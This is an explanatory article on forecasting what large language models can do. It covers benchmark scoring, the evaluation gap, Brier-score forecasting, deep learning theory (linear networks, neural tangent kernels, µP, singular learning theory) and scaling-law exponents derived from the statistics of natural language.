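# Predicting What AI Models Can Do: Deep Learning Theory, Interpretability and Evaluation

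## What it means to predict a model's capabilities

Capability prediction means trying to state in advance what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will be able to do. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A capability is what a model can do on a kind of task under stated conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools available and the time allowed. The conditions matter because the same model may fail a mathematics problem if it has to answer at once but solve it if it can write out its working first.

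A model's capabilities are hard to predict because nobody programs them in. Developers write a training procedure and choose the data, then learn what the model can do largely by testing it.

### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer below and passes the result to the layer above. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which then stay fixed. Nearly all of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between units. The values the units compute are called activations, and they change with every input text.

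The first and most expensive stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and at each position the network produces a probability for every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The average penalty is the pretraining loss, and pretraining, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) sets out formally, amounts to adjusting the parameters until that average is small. The adjustment proceeds in steps:

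$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\nabla L$ for its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction, and $\eta$ controls how far.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. It is usually estimated as $C \approx 6NT$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of training tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies this estimate to standard networks that use every parameter on every token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of a family of open models at the Allen Institute for AI. The larger model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining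 phase, so the formula gives about $10^{24}$ operations for that phase. Pretraining, including two short follow-up stages on selected data and long documents, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a model people can use. For Olmo 3, this took about nine more days and had three parts: fine-tuning on worked examples, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check.

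Developers then run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking rule. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version of the 32-billion-parameter model, scored 96.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems, 78.1 on a harder mathematics contest (AIME 2025) and 57.5 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Its predecessor Olmo 2, with the same number of parameters, scored 0.9 on AIME 2025. Both the data and the post-training had changed, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of ability.

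Researchers call such tests, and the practical work they stand in for, downstream tasks, to distinguish them from next-token prediction. The two are linked only indirectly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a multiple-choice score is computed from a model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives the four answer options probabilities of 0.020, 0.015, 0.010 and 0.005, with the rest spread over text that is not an option. The marking software discards the rest and rescales the four to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It then takes the option with the largest probability as the model's choice and records 1 if that choice is correct and 0 if it is not. A small shift in probability between the top two options can therefore change the score while the loss hardly changes.

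### Three prediction problems

Prediction before training means working out what a planned model will be able to do when there is no model to examine yet. The company planning it works from the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute its budget allows.

Once a model exists, predicting its capabilities means predicting how it will do on a task, or on a single input, that nobody has tested. Researchers have far more evidence at this stage because they can inspect the parameters, record the activations and look up results on similar questions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which tries to define the field, gives the example of a data team that wants a language model to reformat messy records, but only the ones it will get right. The team needs a forecast for each record before it pays to run the model.

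How useful a model is in practice also depends on the people using it and their circumstances. The same paper gives the example of a software firm that wants to know how many working hours an AI assistant will save over the next six months, which forecasting the model's performance question by question cannot settle. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. It attributes the gap to outdated benchmarks, narrow tasks and contamination (test questions appearing in the training data).

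Developers have wanted the first kind of forecast for years. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives two reasons. GPT-4's training run was too large for extensive tuning of the model itself, so OpenAI needed methods that behaved the same way on small models as on GPT-4. OpenAI also wrote that having a sense of a model's capabilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment".

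Schaeffer and colleagues say governments need to predict capabilities for regulation, taxation and safety. They point out that pretraining loss is hard to translate into effects on jobs or harm to the public. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments may impose useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for firm evidence. Developers face a similar dilemma. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. A better forecast could have shown whether the safeguards were necessary. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus that the evaluation gap needs closing promptly, even among countries that otherwise regulate AI quite differently.

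### What makes a prediction reliable

Before GPT-4's training finished, OpenAI registered predictions of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

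Registering the forecast first was the right procedure, because anyone can find a curve that fits a result they already know. For the same reason, a forecast has to be tested on cases that weren't used to build it. A rule with enough adjustable parameters can fit any past results and still fail on new ones.

A forecast also needs an error range, and OpenAI published no numerical range with its forecast. A forecast of 70%, give or take 3 points, calls for a different release decision than one of 70%, give or take 25 points. Without a range, it is also unclear how large a miss would count as failure.

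A useful forecasting method has to beat a simple baseline. If a model has answered 90% of past questions correctly, a forecaster who predicts success every time will usually be right, but won't help the user identify which questions the model is likely to get wrong. The method should also stay accurate under distribution shift, which occurs when people apply a claim to inputs that differ from those on which they established it. This requirement is the hardest to meet and often the most important, because people mostly want forecasts about situations unlike the test.

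Judging forecasts against a baseline takes a scoring rule. A common choice is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of success $p_i$ and the outcome $v_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - v_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect. For example, suppose a model answers three of five questions correctly. One forecaster knows only that the model averages 60%, and forecasts 0.6 for every question. A second looks at each question and gives graded probabilities. A third ranks the questions much as the second does but claims certainty. The table shows each forecast, with its squared error in brackets.

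| Question | Outcome | Constant | Graded | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.6 (0.16) | 0.9 (0.01) | 1 (0) |
| 2 | right | 0.6 (0.16) | 0.8 (0.04) | 1 (0) |
| 3 | wrong | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.7 (0.49) | 1 (1) |
| 4 | right | 0.6 (0.16) | 0.4 (0.36) | 0 (1) |
| 5 | wrong | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.2 (0.04) | 0 (0) |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.188 | 0.40 |

The graded forecaster beats the baseline. The certain one calls three questions out of five correctly and still does much worse than someone who never looked at the questions. (Five questions are far too few to judge a real forecaster.)

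The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of success is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is zero only when $p = q$. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 expects a score of 0.21, one who says 0.9 expects 0.25, and one who claims certainty expects 0.30. Even a forecaster who knows the exact chance cannot expect to score below 0.21, so scores of this kind mean little without the baseline.

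By this standard, simple methods do poorly on individual questions. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained twelve basic predictors for each of 41 language models to judge, from a question's text alone, whether the model would answer it correctly. They built the predictors on part of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and scored them on held-back questions. On a rescaled Brier score, where 0 matches the constant forecast and 1 is perfect, most scored slightly above or below 0 and the best reached about 0.15. On a different benchmark, the predictors could pass fewer questions to their models while keeping errors under a set limit. That drop also reflects how accurate the models were on the second test, and predictors that see only the question text are a weak baseline, so these results are better evidence about the simplest methods than about what is possible.

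### Why an average says little about any one task

Two models that each score 60% on a ten-question test may share as few as two correct answers, for example if one gets questions 1 to 6 right and the other gets questions 5 to 10 right. If their errors were independent, then on a long test both would be right on 36% of questions, both wrong on 16%, and only one right on the other 48%. The overlap must be larger when both scores are high. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) shows that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so raw agreement between strong models is weak evidence that they work alike.

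Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared real models that all scored above 60% and found that pairs of them gave different answers on 16 to 38% of MMLU-Pro questions and 17 to 32% of GPQA questions. These figures include cases where both models were wrong in different ways, so the share of questions that only one model got right is smaller. The choice of model still affected the results when Yang and Wang had eight models re-mark the pupils' essays from a large trial of a literacy programme. The estimated benefit of the programme ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using the original human markers.

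A single model's average score also hides which tasks it is likely to fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on a mathematics contest. Predicting from that average alone gives the easiest problem the same chance of success as the hardest. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can tell when to take the wheel. Two more fail on combinations of bends and fog, so predicting their failures takes a slightly more complex rule. The last two succeed as often as the others, but no simple rule predicts their failures, so a passenger can't plan around them.

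A less accurate system can therefore be more useful. In a constructed example from Pacchiardi and colleagues, one system is right 66% of the time and forecasts of its correctness score 0.132, where lower is better. Another is right only 50% of the time, but its forecasts score 0.029. Someone who can hand doubtful cases to a person may well prefer the second system. Predictability is not enough by itself, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so Pacchiardi and colleagues judge accuracy and predictability together.

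### Four research programmes

Four research programmes try to do better than an average.

The first seeks a mathematical theory of training, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls "learning mechanics". It mainly addresses models not yet trained, by deriving their overall behaviour from the network, the data and the update rule.

Extrapolation addresses the same problem without requiring a theory. Researchers measure a series of smaller models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and use it to predict the value for a larger model.

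Interpretability researchers study a trained network to find the internal mechanisms behind its answers and predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and their own programme to physics.

The last programme redesigns the tests. Zhou and colleagues, for example, rate each question on 18 kinds of demand and match those ratings to a model's measured abilities. The programme mainly aims to predict how a trained model will perform on new tasks and, in the longer term, in real use.

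## The case for a mathematical theory of training

If training followed known equations, a developer could calculate the result of a run before paying for it. Simon and colleagues argue that such equations are beginning to appear. They point out that the developer chooses the network, the data, the objective and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step. Training is still hard to predict because billions of parameters interact and nobody has a simple description of natural data.

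Physicists have a similar problem with gases, and they get round it by predicting pressure and temperature instead of the path of each molecule. Learning mechanics has the same aim. It studies how a network changes during training, describes coarse averages such as the loss, and commits to numbers that an experiment can contradict. Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that it is possible:

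1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions.
2. Networks become easier to describe as their width (the number of units in a layer) or their depth (the number of layers) approaches infinity.
3. Some aggregate measurements obey simple empirical laws.
4. Theorists can work out how to set some hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate $\eta$.
5. Different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with different designs produce nearly identical images from the same random noise.

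One of the empirical laws gives a falsifiable number for sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When researchers train a network on its whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically climbs and then hovers near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A short calculation explains this level. If the loss were a bowl, $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, one step of gradient descent would turn $w$ into $(1-\eta h)w$. The weight would move closer to the minimum at each step if the curvature $h$ were below $2/\eta$, and overshoot it by more each time if $h were above. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. In real networks the loss is not an exact bowl, and the growing oscillations push the weights back towards flatter regions. Theorists can explain this levelling off well, but they have no quantitative account of why sharpness climbs in realistic networks.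 They have also not fully extended the theory to the small batches and adaptive optimisers that language model developers use.

### Which patterns a network learns first

A deep linear network is a neural network without the nonlinear step inside each unit. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network can compute only what a single matrix could. Its training is still nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network learns.

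They describe the task by the correlations between inputs and outputs, and use a standard decomposition to split these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength $s$ measures how strongly the two are correlated. If the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, a strong mode might separate plants from animals and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

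For a single mode, a two-layer network has in effect one weight in each layer, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(s - w_1w_2)^2$. With small steps, gradient descent changes $w_1$ at the rate $w_2(s-w_1w_2)$ and $w_2$ at the rate $w_1(s-w_1w_2)$. Let $a = w_1w_2$ be the amount of the mode that the network has learned. If the two weights start out equal, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a)$$

Growth is slow at first, because each weight grows in proportion to the other and both are small. It then speeds up, and slows again as $a$ approaches $s$. Starting from $a_0$, the mode reaches half its final strength at

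$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

For example, if two modes with $s=4$ and $s=1$ both start from 0.01, the stronger one reaches half strength at $\ln(399)/8 \approx 0.75$ and the weaker one at $\ln(99)/2 \approx 2.3$. One unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps, so with a learning rate of 0.001 these times are about 750 and 2,300 steps.

| Time | Strong mode learned ($s=4$) | Weak mode learned ($s=1$) |
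|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 7% |
| 1.5 | nearly 100% | 17% |
| 2.3 | 100% | 50% |
| 3.5 | 100% | 92% |

The strong mode is almost complete before the weak one has visibly started. This happens because the network has more than one layer. With a single layer, the equation would be $da/dt = s-a$, and every mode would reach half its final strength at about $t = 0.7$, whatever its value of $s$.

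The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the layers start out small and aligned with the modes. Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations that started from small random weights, and the learning curves closely matched. A nonlinear network also followed the curves reasonably well on the same task, with 32 items and 1,000 features arranged in a family tree, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem. Later studies reviewed by Simon and colleagues found that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, which supports the qualitative lesson. But calculating precise learning times for a language model would require a list of the modes in ordinary text and their strengths, which no theory of nonlinear networks provides.

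### The neural tangent kernel

The other well-understood simplification keeps the network's nonlinear response to its input, but treats its output as a linear function of the parameters. Close to the starting parameters $\theta_0$, the output is approximately

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how sensitive the output for input $x$ is to each parameter. The neural tangent kernel compares these lists for two inputs:

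$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$$

The kernel is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way. Suppose the network's output on a training example is too low by 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step on the squared error raises the output on any other input by 0.1 times the kernel between the two inputs. If the kernel is 0.8, the other output rises by 0.08, and if it is 0, the other output doesn't change. Training therefore spreads each correction to other inputs according to their similarity to the training example.

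If the kernel never changes, the effect of all the steps together has a known formula, called kernel regression:

$$\hat f(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\delta I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ holds the correct answers for the training examples, $\mathbf{K}$ holds the similarities among them, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds their similarities to the new input, and $\delta$ is an optional penalty that smooths the fit. We can use the formula to compute the trained network's answer without training the network. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel does stay constant in the limit of infinite width.

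This makes it possible to forecast test error. Any kernel comes with a set of basic functions, its eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that governs how readily the kernel learns it. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, showed that with $n$ training examples and no penalty, the kernel learns each function to the degree

$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ is chosen so that } \sum_i L_i = n$$

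The functions compete for a fixed budget of $n$. If the target is a mixture of them with weights $v_i$ and the data contain no noise, the expected squared error on new inputs is

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\,\sum_i (1-L_i)^2v_i^2$$

For example, suppose a kernel has 40 eigenfunctions, ten with each of the eigenvalues 9, 4, 1/4 and 1/9, and there are 20 training examples. Then $\kappa = 1$ satisfies the budget, and the four groups have learnabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The factor at the front is 4. If the target is one of the most learnable functions, the expected error is $4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.04$. If it is one of the least learnable, the error is $4 \times 0.9^2 = 3.24$, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero. The formula therefore predicts, before any training, that the same network with the same amount of data will do very well on the first target and very badly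 on the second.

The budget rule is exact for kernel regression, and wide networks followed it approximately in experiments on a toy problem. The error formula relies on an approximation that researchers have checked by experiment but not proved. To use the formula, a forecaster must also know the whole distribution of the data and the function the network is supposed to learn, which is why Simon, Dickens and colleagues call this kind of formula "omniscient".

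### Why a fixed kernel is a poor model of a large network

A network whose kernel never changes keeps the internal features it had before training. Whether this happens depends on how the developer scales the output. Suppose the output is the sum of $n$ units' contributions divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If every contribution changes by $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a helpful direction, the output changes by 1. With 10,000 units, each needs to change by only 0.01, so the network can fit the data while its internal features stay almost the same. Theorists call this the lazy regime. If the developer divides by $n$ instead, each contribution has to change by about 1 to have the same effect, and the features adapt to the data, which is called the rich or feature-learning regime.

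The effect also appears in small networks. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network of 200 units learns to imitate one with three units. With an output multiplier of 0.1, its weights grow and cluster around the directions of those three units. With a multiplier of 30, the loss still falls but the weights barely move.

Feature learning strongly affects how much data a network needs. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained an image network to tell dogs from horses and compared it with its neural tangent kernels at infinite width and at the network's actual width. The error fell as a power of the number of training images, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the actual-width kernel. At those rates, halving the error takes about 10 times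 as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the actual-width kernel. With a fixed training set, widening the network helped at first but eventually made it worse, as its performance moved towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

Vyas and colleagues also found that the network's kernel kept improving through most of training, which the theory rules out at infinite width. They explain that the equivalence applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but nearly all practical networks have far more examples than units per layer. Their tests used small images, and they don't claim the same gap for every task. Kernel theory may be a better guide to fine-tuning, where language models stay close to the linear approximation, according to recent evidence cited by Simon and colleagues. For pretraining, it leaves out the feature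 learning that makes large networks effective.

### Carrying settings from narrow networks to wide ones

The study of feature learning at infinite width led to the theory's clearest practical success. A learning rate that is too high makes training unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. Developers want to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, but under standard practice the best rate changes with width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) measured this shift in a simple image network and introduced a solution. The best rate changed by roughly a factor of ten under standard practice as the width grew from 256 to 8,192.

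Each hidden unit adds up signals from all $n$ units in the layer below. At the start of training the weights are random, so the signals partly cancel and their sum grows like $\sqrt{n}$ before the developer rescales it. A training update is built from those same signals, so its contributions reinforce each other and their sum grows like $n$. At a fixed learning rate, the hidden layers of a network 16 times as wide therefore change about 16 times as much per step. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would fix those layers but slow down others that don't have the problem, such as the embedding layer, which looks up a vector for each token.

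Maximal update parameterization, or µP, sets the scaling separately for each kind of layer so that all layers learn at a pace that doesn't depend on width. The table shows what happens under Adam, a common optimiser, when a developer makes a network 16 times wider.

| Setting | Standard practice | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of input weights | unchanged | unchanged |
| Learning rate of hidden weights | unchanged | divided by 16 |
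| Learning rate of output weights | unchanged | divided by 16 |
| Starting variance of output weights | divided by 16 | divided by 256 |

The developer can then tune a narrow model and copy the settings to a wide one. The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* copied settings from a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256 to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The search used 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original GPT-3 settings, and performed about as well as an original GPT-3 model twice its size. The rerun also used a different form of attention, by mistake, and a lower numerical precision, so the settings may not explain the whole difference in loss. In smaller translation experiments, copying settings from a narrow model without µP made training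 fail.

Developers quickly adopted the method. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open models that use variants of it. The paper also notes that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, that Grok-2's configuration files suggest the model used µP, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the work.

µP may not work for the reason the theory gives. The derivation assumes that updates stay aligned with the signals they act on. Kosson and colleagues measured this alignment in language models and found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, kept the pace of learning similar across widths. They conclude that µP mainly makes the start of training gentler, and that developers can get most of the benefit by raising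 the learning rate more gradually in that period.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, offer a different explanation. They identified four differences between µP and standard practice and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all the benefit came from giving the embedding layer a higher learning rate. With that one change, the standard method almost matched µP, and reversing the change in µP brought back the instability. Both explanations are consistent with the practical result, but they weaken the case that the infinite-width theory explains it. Formal proof also lags behind practice. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) identifies a result for linear networks as the first proof that learning rates transfer across widths.

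Transfer is less reliable when more than the width changes. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether settings carry over to deeper networks. In an image experiment in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate chosen on a 12-layer model worked poorly on a much deeper one, although the dataset had also changed. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that the best learning rate also falls as training gets longer, even where transfer across width worked well.

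At larger scale, a fitted curve has beaten the theory. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each. They set the learning rate once by µP, using a model with 2 billion parameters, and once by a formula fitted to many smaller runs:

$$\eta = 38.46\,N^{-0.222}D^{-0.351}$$

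Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so doubling the data lowers the rate by about 22%. The fitted rate gave better scores on English and Chinese knowledge tests at both sizes. Zhou's team also tried separate learning rates for different parts of the network, including the embedding layer, and found no real gain. This seems to conflict with Kalra and Barkeshli's result, but they studied how the best setting changes with width, while Zhou's team looked for a lower loss at a given size.

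### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, starts from the fact that many parameter settings give a network the same behaviour. For example, if the loss for two parameters $u$ and $v$ is $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the best settings form a line instead of a single point.

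The theory measures this freedom by volume. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is called the local learning coefficient. (Researchers also use $\lambda$ for the kernel's eigenvalues, which are unrelated.) If the data fully determine all $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. With two such parameters, making $\epsilon$ 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, the volume becomes only 10 times smaller, so $\lambda$ is 1/2, the same as for one fully determined parameter.

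The theory's main claim is that this number helps decide which solution a learner finds. *Patterning* (2026) explains that when two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower coefficient. In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples prefers, to a good approximation, the solution with the smallest value of

$$nL + \lambda\ln n$$

Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.45 and a coefficient of 50. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 569 and 795, so the crude solution has the lower total. With 10,000 examples they are about 5,092 and 4,960, so the complex solution has the lower total. The learner switches at around 7,100 examples. Researchers in developmental interpretability, who study how a network's internal structure forms, hope to understand training as a series of such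 switches. But developers use gradient descent, not Bayesian learning, so researchers have to test by experiment whether real networks follow this rule.

The coefficient can distinguish models trained in different ways even when their training losses are similar, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability. It has also marked stages of learning in small language models. The best recent test on a larger model is *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), in which Ji, Wang and Sun gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets to close. Pythia-1B is an open model whose developers released 154 snapshots from training. The researchers first switched off parts of the network to find out which ones the task relied on, then measured the shape of the loss around each of the network's 144 components.

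In the final model, components with higher estimated coefficients tended to matter more to the task, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). During training, a simpler measure of curvature rose and fell with each component's importance, with a typical correlation of 0.51. Most of that agreement reflected a trend across the whole model, since pairing a component's curvature with the importance of a typical component instead of its own still gave 0.50.

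Ji and colleagues also tested what the theory adds to ordinary curvature. Close to the trained weights, the main correction beyond curvature was typically about 0.03% of the estimate. They found that the standard way of estimating the coefficient moves weights by several times their own size and changes the model's predictions, which casts doubt on how local earlier estimates for large models were. The correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The experiment covers one model and one artificial task. The researchers compared two measurements of skills the model already had at each snapshot and did not use the coefficient to forecast a skill before it appeared.

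### From training to named abilities

Together, these theories can predict the test error of a kernel, the order in which a simple network learns its modes, and a good learning rate for a wide model, but none predicts whether a language model will be able to write a working database query. Theorists cannot yet reliably derive even the rate at which loss improves for realistic networks.

In the GPT-3 experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, the µP model had a lower loss than the rerun but did not score higher on every task. With no examples in the prompt, it scored 72.0 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, compared with 66.7 for the rerun. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 74.7 with several examples, below the rerun's 77.1. The settings transferred successfully, but a developer could not have predicted from that alone which scores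 would rise.

*Tensor Programs V* also points out that, puzzlingly, the best learning rate stops changing at a modest width while the function the network computes keeps changing as the network gets wider. Transfer would be useless if the function settled just as quickly, because there would be no reason to train the large model. The small model can therefore help in choosing the large model's settings, but it is a poor guide to what the large model will be able to do.

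Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare the study of a network's capabilities and goals to psychology, and place it furthest from their own level of study, which they compare to physics. Meaningful categories are hard to put into equations. Nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Forecasting a named ability with the kernel formula, for example, would require expressing "can debug this program" as a mixture of the kernel's eigenfunctions. Simon and colleagues look to interpretability to connect the two levels by identifying mechanisms inside a network that a theory of training would then have to explain.

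## Deriving the rate of improvement from the structure of data

Theorists have recently calculated how fast a small language model's average loss falls as its training data grows. The loss usually follows a curve of the form

$$L(P) = L_\infty + A P^{-\alpha}$$

Here $P$ is the number of training tokens, and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The excess loss is the loss minus $L_\infty$. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how fast the excess loss falls as data grows, since each doubling of $P$ multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$.

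Fitting $L_\infty$, $A$ and $\alpha$ to a few training runs is useful for extrapolation, but a good fit is weak evidence about why the loss falls, because several incompatible theories predict the same kind of curve. The fitted exponent also depends heavily on the assumed floor. Suppose 100 times as much data lowers the loss from 3.0 to 2.5. If the floor is 2.0, the excess has halved and the exponent is 0.15. If the floor is zero, the exponent is 0.04. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can understate exponents by more than a factor of two. This flexibility makes it easy to match a theory to a known exponent. Correctly predicting the exponent from separate measurements of the text is far better evidence for a theory, because much less can be adjusted to make the prediction fit.

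### From correlations in text to an exponent

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) make such a calculation in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, starting from the fact that distant words are only weakly related. For each distance $n$, they count how often each pair of tokens occurs $n$ positions apart and subtract the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The strongest pattern in these differences fades roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.

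A finite sample of text makes these counts noisy. With $P$ tokens the noise is about $1/\sqrt{P}$, and a model can learn to use a token $n$ positions back only if the correlation stands out above it. Setting $n^{-\beta}$ equal to $P^{-1/2}$ gives the longest useful context:

$$n^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. Let $H_n$ be the entropy of the next token given the previous $n$, which is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only those $n$ tokens. Cagnetta's team assume that it approaches its floor as

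$$H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

A model trained on $P$ tokens can use about $n^*$ tokens of context, so its excess loss is proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, which gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, $\beta$ is 0.88 and $\gamma$ is 0.325. Doubling the data lengthens the useful context by a factor of $2^{1/1.76}$, or about 1.48. The longer context multiplies the excess loss by $1.48^{-0.325}$, or about 0.88, a cut of about 12%.

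To test the prediction, the researchers trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style networks from scratch on different amounts of TinyStories. They also trained GPT-2-style networks on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted $\alpha = \gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
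| Measured $\alpha$, first five points on the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured $\alpha$, all points used (12 and 8) | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Predicted cut in excess loss per doubling of data | 12% | 9% |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss | 42 times as much | about 140 times as much |

The agreement is good for a formula that was not fitted to these curves. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts down as the fit includes larger datasets, until it only just overlaps the prediction. This is compatible with the theory, because the useful context eventually approaches the longest context the network can process. WikiText is a weaker test because the predicted range is wide and correlations there fade at two different rates. The researchers used the rate for distances up to about 32 tokens.

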